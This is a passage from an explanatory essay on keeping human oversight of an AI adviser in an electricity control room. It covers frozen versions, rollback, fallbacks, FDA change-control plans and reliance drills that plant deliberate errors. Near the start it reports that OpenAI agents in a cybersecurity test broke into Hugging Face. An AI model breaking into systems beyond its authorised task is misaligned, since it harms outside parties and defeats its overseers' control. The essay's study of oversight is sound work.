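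OpenAI imposed further restrictions in August 2026, for two reasons given in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that the evaluation organisation METR investigated. There was also early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of cybersecurity capability that OpenAI calls "Critical". Evidence of capability lets a company act before a model has misbehaved. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, and many stayed paused until it could move them to more secure environments. The grid company could likewise restore its AI system's authority over routine balancing first and over emergencies last.

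### Frozen versions, rollback and simpler fallbacks

In an emergency, the company could replace the adviser with a frozen version instead of limiting it. When an engineer declares an emergency or a set of sensor readings indicates one, the operator's screen would switch from the adviser that changes every month to a version that has not changed since its last full test. The company would have to freeze that version's instructions, notes and tools as well as its weights.

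A frozen version allows the company to rely on tests that take too much work to repeat every month. Computers can easily rerun simulated emergencies after every update, but exercises with operators and reviews by outside experts take many people several days. However, the frozen version becomes outdated as the grid changes. The operator will also know it less well because she works with the other version every day. And if an emergency develops slowly, the switch to it may come too late.

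Which version is safer depends largely on how well the company tests its updates. Suppose the frozen version's chance of failing in an emergency rises by 0.3 percentage points a month as the grid changes, or 3.6 points after a year. The updated version keeps up with the grid, but each update has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a fault that ruins half of all emergency plans. If nobody finds these faults, they add about 23 points to its chance of failure after a year. If tests remove 90 per cent of them, they add only 2.9 points, and the updated version is slightly safer than the frozen one.

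Rollback means restoring an earlier version after an update turns out to be faulty. It requires a complete copy of that version, and someone has to notice the fault first. Anthropic needed weeks to trace the complaints about Claude Code, and OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Rollback is therefore of little use to an operator with four minutes unless the earlier version is already running alongside the new one. If it is, her screen could show a warning when the two recommend different plans. The restored version may behave differently from before if it has access to notes that the faulty version wrote.

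A simpler fallback takes over when the adviser stops, misses a deadline or proposes a plan that the operator rejects. It might be a fixed list of the order in which to cut power to districts, which engineers have checked against the physics of the grid. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which a contract names a backup and the task transfers automatically if the first agent misses a checkpoint. They also warn that many agents can fail together if they rely heavily on a few underlying models. A backup adviser built on the same model as the first might therefore repeat its mistake.

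The fallback doesn't have to be very good to help. By the earlier harm figures, checking the adviser's plan did more harm than good when the operator's only alternative was to do nothing, which does 80 points of harm. With a fallback that does 40 points of harm, checking prevents 4.8 points on average by catching faulty plans and adds only 1.4 by rejecting sound ones. Ignoring the time it takes, checking is worthwhile as long as the fallback does less than about 68 points of harm. But a fixed list is designed for a particular kind of grid failure, and it could make things worse in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

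### Rules for changing a system in use

Medical-device regulators already have to decide how much a manufacturer may change an AI system without asking again. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

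FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system, test it and tell users what has changed. It also states the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the manufacturer can't resolve a change's failure in testing, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The guidance applies to devices that rarely change and to those that learn continuously.

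The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one. A comparison with only the previous version could miss a slow decline. If each monthly version of the grid adviser were allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last, the adviser could be 12 points worse after two years without failing a comparison.

Setting the pass mark before the test matters because a strict mark rejects many good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose the original adviser failed in 20 of 200 simulated emergencies, and the company installs an update only if it fails in no more than 20 of a fresh set of 200. A version whose true failure rate had risen from 10 to 15 per cent would pass only about 3 per cent of the time, but a version exactly as good as the original would fail the test about 44 per cent of the time through bad luck. A company that could choose the pass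 mark after seeing the results would be tempted to relax it, which would let through bad versions as well as unlucky ones.

The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may break the law. The FDA's 2025 edition keeps the three parts. Changes outside the plan still need a new application, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025). A similar plan for the grid would have to cover the adviser's notes and instructions as well as its retraining. It would still offer little protection against a kind of emergency that the tests did not include.

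Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems and requires their providers to take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning, where biased outputs affect the data the system later learns from. The grid adviser could easily fall into such a loop, because its log can record a needless cut as a success, and the next version would then learn to recommend more such cuts.

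Neither article yet binds providers of high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The list includes safety components in electricity supply, so the December 2027 date would probably apply to the invented adviser.

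### Testing whether people can still judge

A company can test whether its staff still notice mistakes by inserting some into the AI's advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call a person over-reliant if they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly worsens the advice, and people pass if they reject it. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to see whether employees will click on them.

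An investigator can introduce deliberate errors by editing an AI system's advice by hand or by instructing the system to mislead. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a false but convincing answer to a question about a patient's heart sounds. It named the wrong heart condition and gave a plausible explanation, although it typically answers correctly without that instruction. For doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients, Hunter and colleagues suggest putting a deliberate error in about one email in 1,000, with software that stops the doctor from sending it.

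Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic but also the most dangerous. Hunter and colleagues advise particular caution where time is short, decisions are irreversible or there are few safeguards. Managers can schedule drills away from emergencies, or let staff suspend a drill when an emergency occurs. Hunter and colleagues say nuclear command should run drills only in a separate training environment. The grid company should probably do the same for emergency plans, using a simulator, but it could insert faulty plans into routine work if its software blocked them from taking effect.

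One drill per 1,000 recommendations would give the control room about five a year. If the operator caught all five, her true catch rate could still be as low as 55 per cent. One drill per 100 would give 48 a year, which is enough for a useful estimate and might also keep her in the habit of checking recommendations.

The company could combine these drills with an announced exercise to learn why an operator misses faults. Unannounced drills alone can't show whether the earlier fall in her catch rate to 30 per cent came from lost attention, lost skill or some of both. In an announced exercise, she knows that some plans are faulty and checks every one. Of 20 faulty plans, she should catch about 16 if she had lost only attention, 12 if she had lost some of both, and six if she had lost only skill. More reminders might help in the first case, but in the last she needs training.

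Drills can also make staff anxious, because they never know when someone is tricking them, or lead them to reject good advice. Some may turn to AI tools that the company doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend discussing each drill with the people involved, and trying a simple warning before courses or changes in procedure. The company could also include some sound plans that look strange and count rejecting them as an error, so that an operator can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

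Hunter and colleagues argue that reliance drills should become standard practice, but they report no measured benefit. They outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions alone, with AI help, or with AI help and one or two drills. It would test whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they make people too sceptical. Until such a trial has results, drills are better justified as a way to measure over-reliance than as a way to reduce it. The ten-second pause that Srinivasan and Thomason tested has better experimental support, though not from emergencies.

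Practice without the system addresses lost skill more directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI system would normally do, despite some loss of efficiency, and asking experts to explain their judgements in detail. If the operators worked out one plan in 20 before seeing the adviser's, they would get about 20 practice cases a month between them. Nearly all would be routine, so the operators would still need a simulator to practise for emergencies. Tomašev and colleagues don't measure how much practice is enough, and the colonoscopy studies didn't test whether regular practice preserves skill.

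### Deciding before the crisis

The main objection to approval steps and fallbacks is that they take time. In an emergency, a check that normally protects people may delay the response long enough for a failure to spread. Requests for approval can also overwhelm the people who answer them, as happened with Waymo's taxis during the San Francisco power cut.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that verification causes delay and suggest lighter checks for low-stakes tasks. They also want people to face more "cognitive friction" when a system is uncertain or encounters something unexpected, for example by having to justify a decision. In a crisis, this friction would slow the operator down when delay does the most harm, so the proposal is better suited to situations where people have time to stop and think.

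With the fallback in place, a check by the operator reduces harm by about 3.4 points on average. A two-minute check is worth doing only if each minute of delay causes less than about 1.7 points of harm. If each minute causes 5 points, she would do better to accept the adviser's plan at once.

Preparation can change this result. If she has rehearsed a short list of questions and can finish in 30 seconds, the delay loses only 2.5 points. The full check was assumed to catch 80 per cent of faulty plans, but this shorter one is worthwhile if it catches at least 65 per cent. Simulator trials could test whether operators can catch that many in 30 seconds. Letting the adviser make small cuts immediately could also slow the failure and give her more time. The company can therefore require approval only for the few actions where a mistake would do the most damage.

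The company also has to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. It could set a rule beforehand that the software will apply the fixed list of cuts if two independent sets of instruments show a spreading failure and she hasn't responded after three minutes. The company could consult hospitals and residents about the list in advance, because four minutes is too short to consult them during a failure. It would also have to name someone with the authority to suspend the rule, because a rule written for one kind of failure may be harmful in another.

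Some failures spread within seconds, too fast for even a rehearsed check. Asking for approval then adds little safety and may only make the operator responsible for a decision she couldn't control. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for putting a person in the process mainly to absorb the blame. For these failures, the company has to choose in advance between letting the adviser act alone and installing a fixed device. If the company has no good evidence about how the adviser behaves in such failures, the fixed device is probably safer for any failure its engineers can describe well enough to test.
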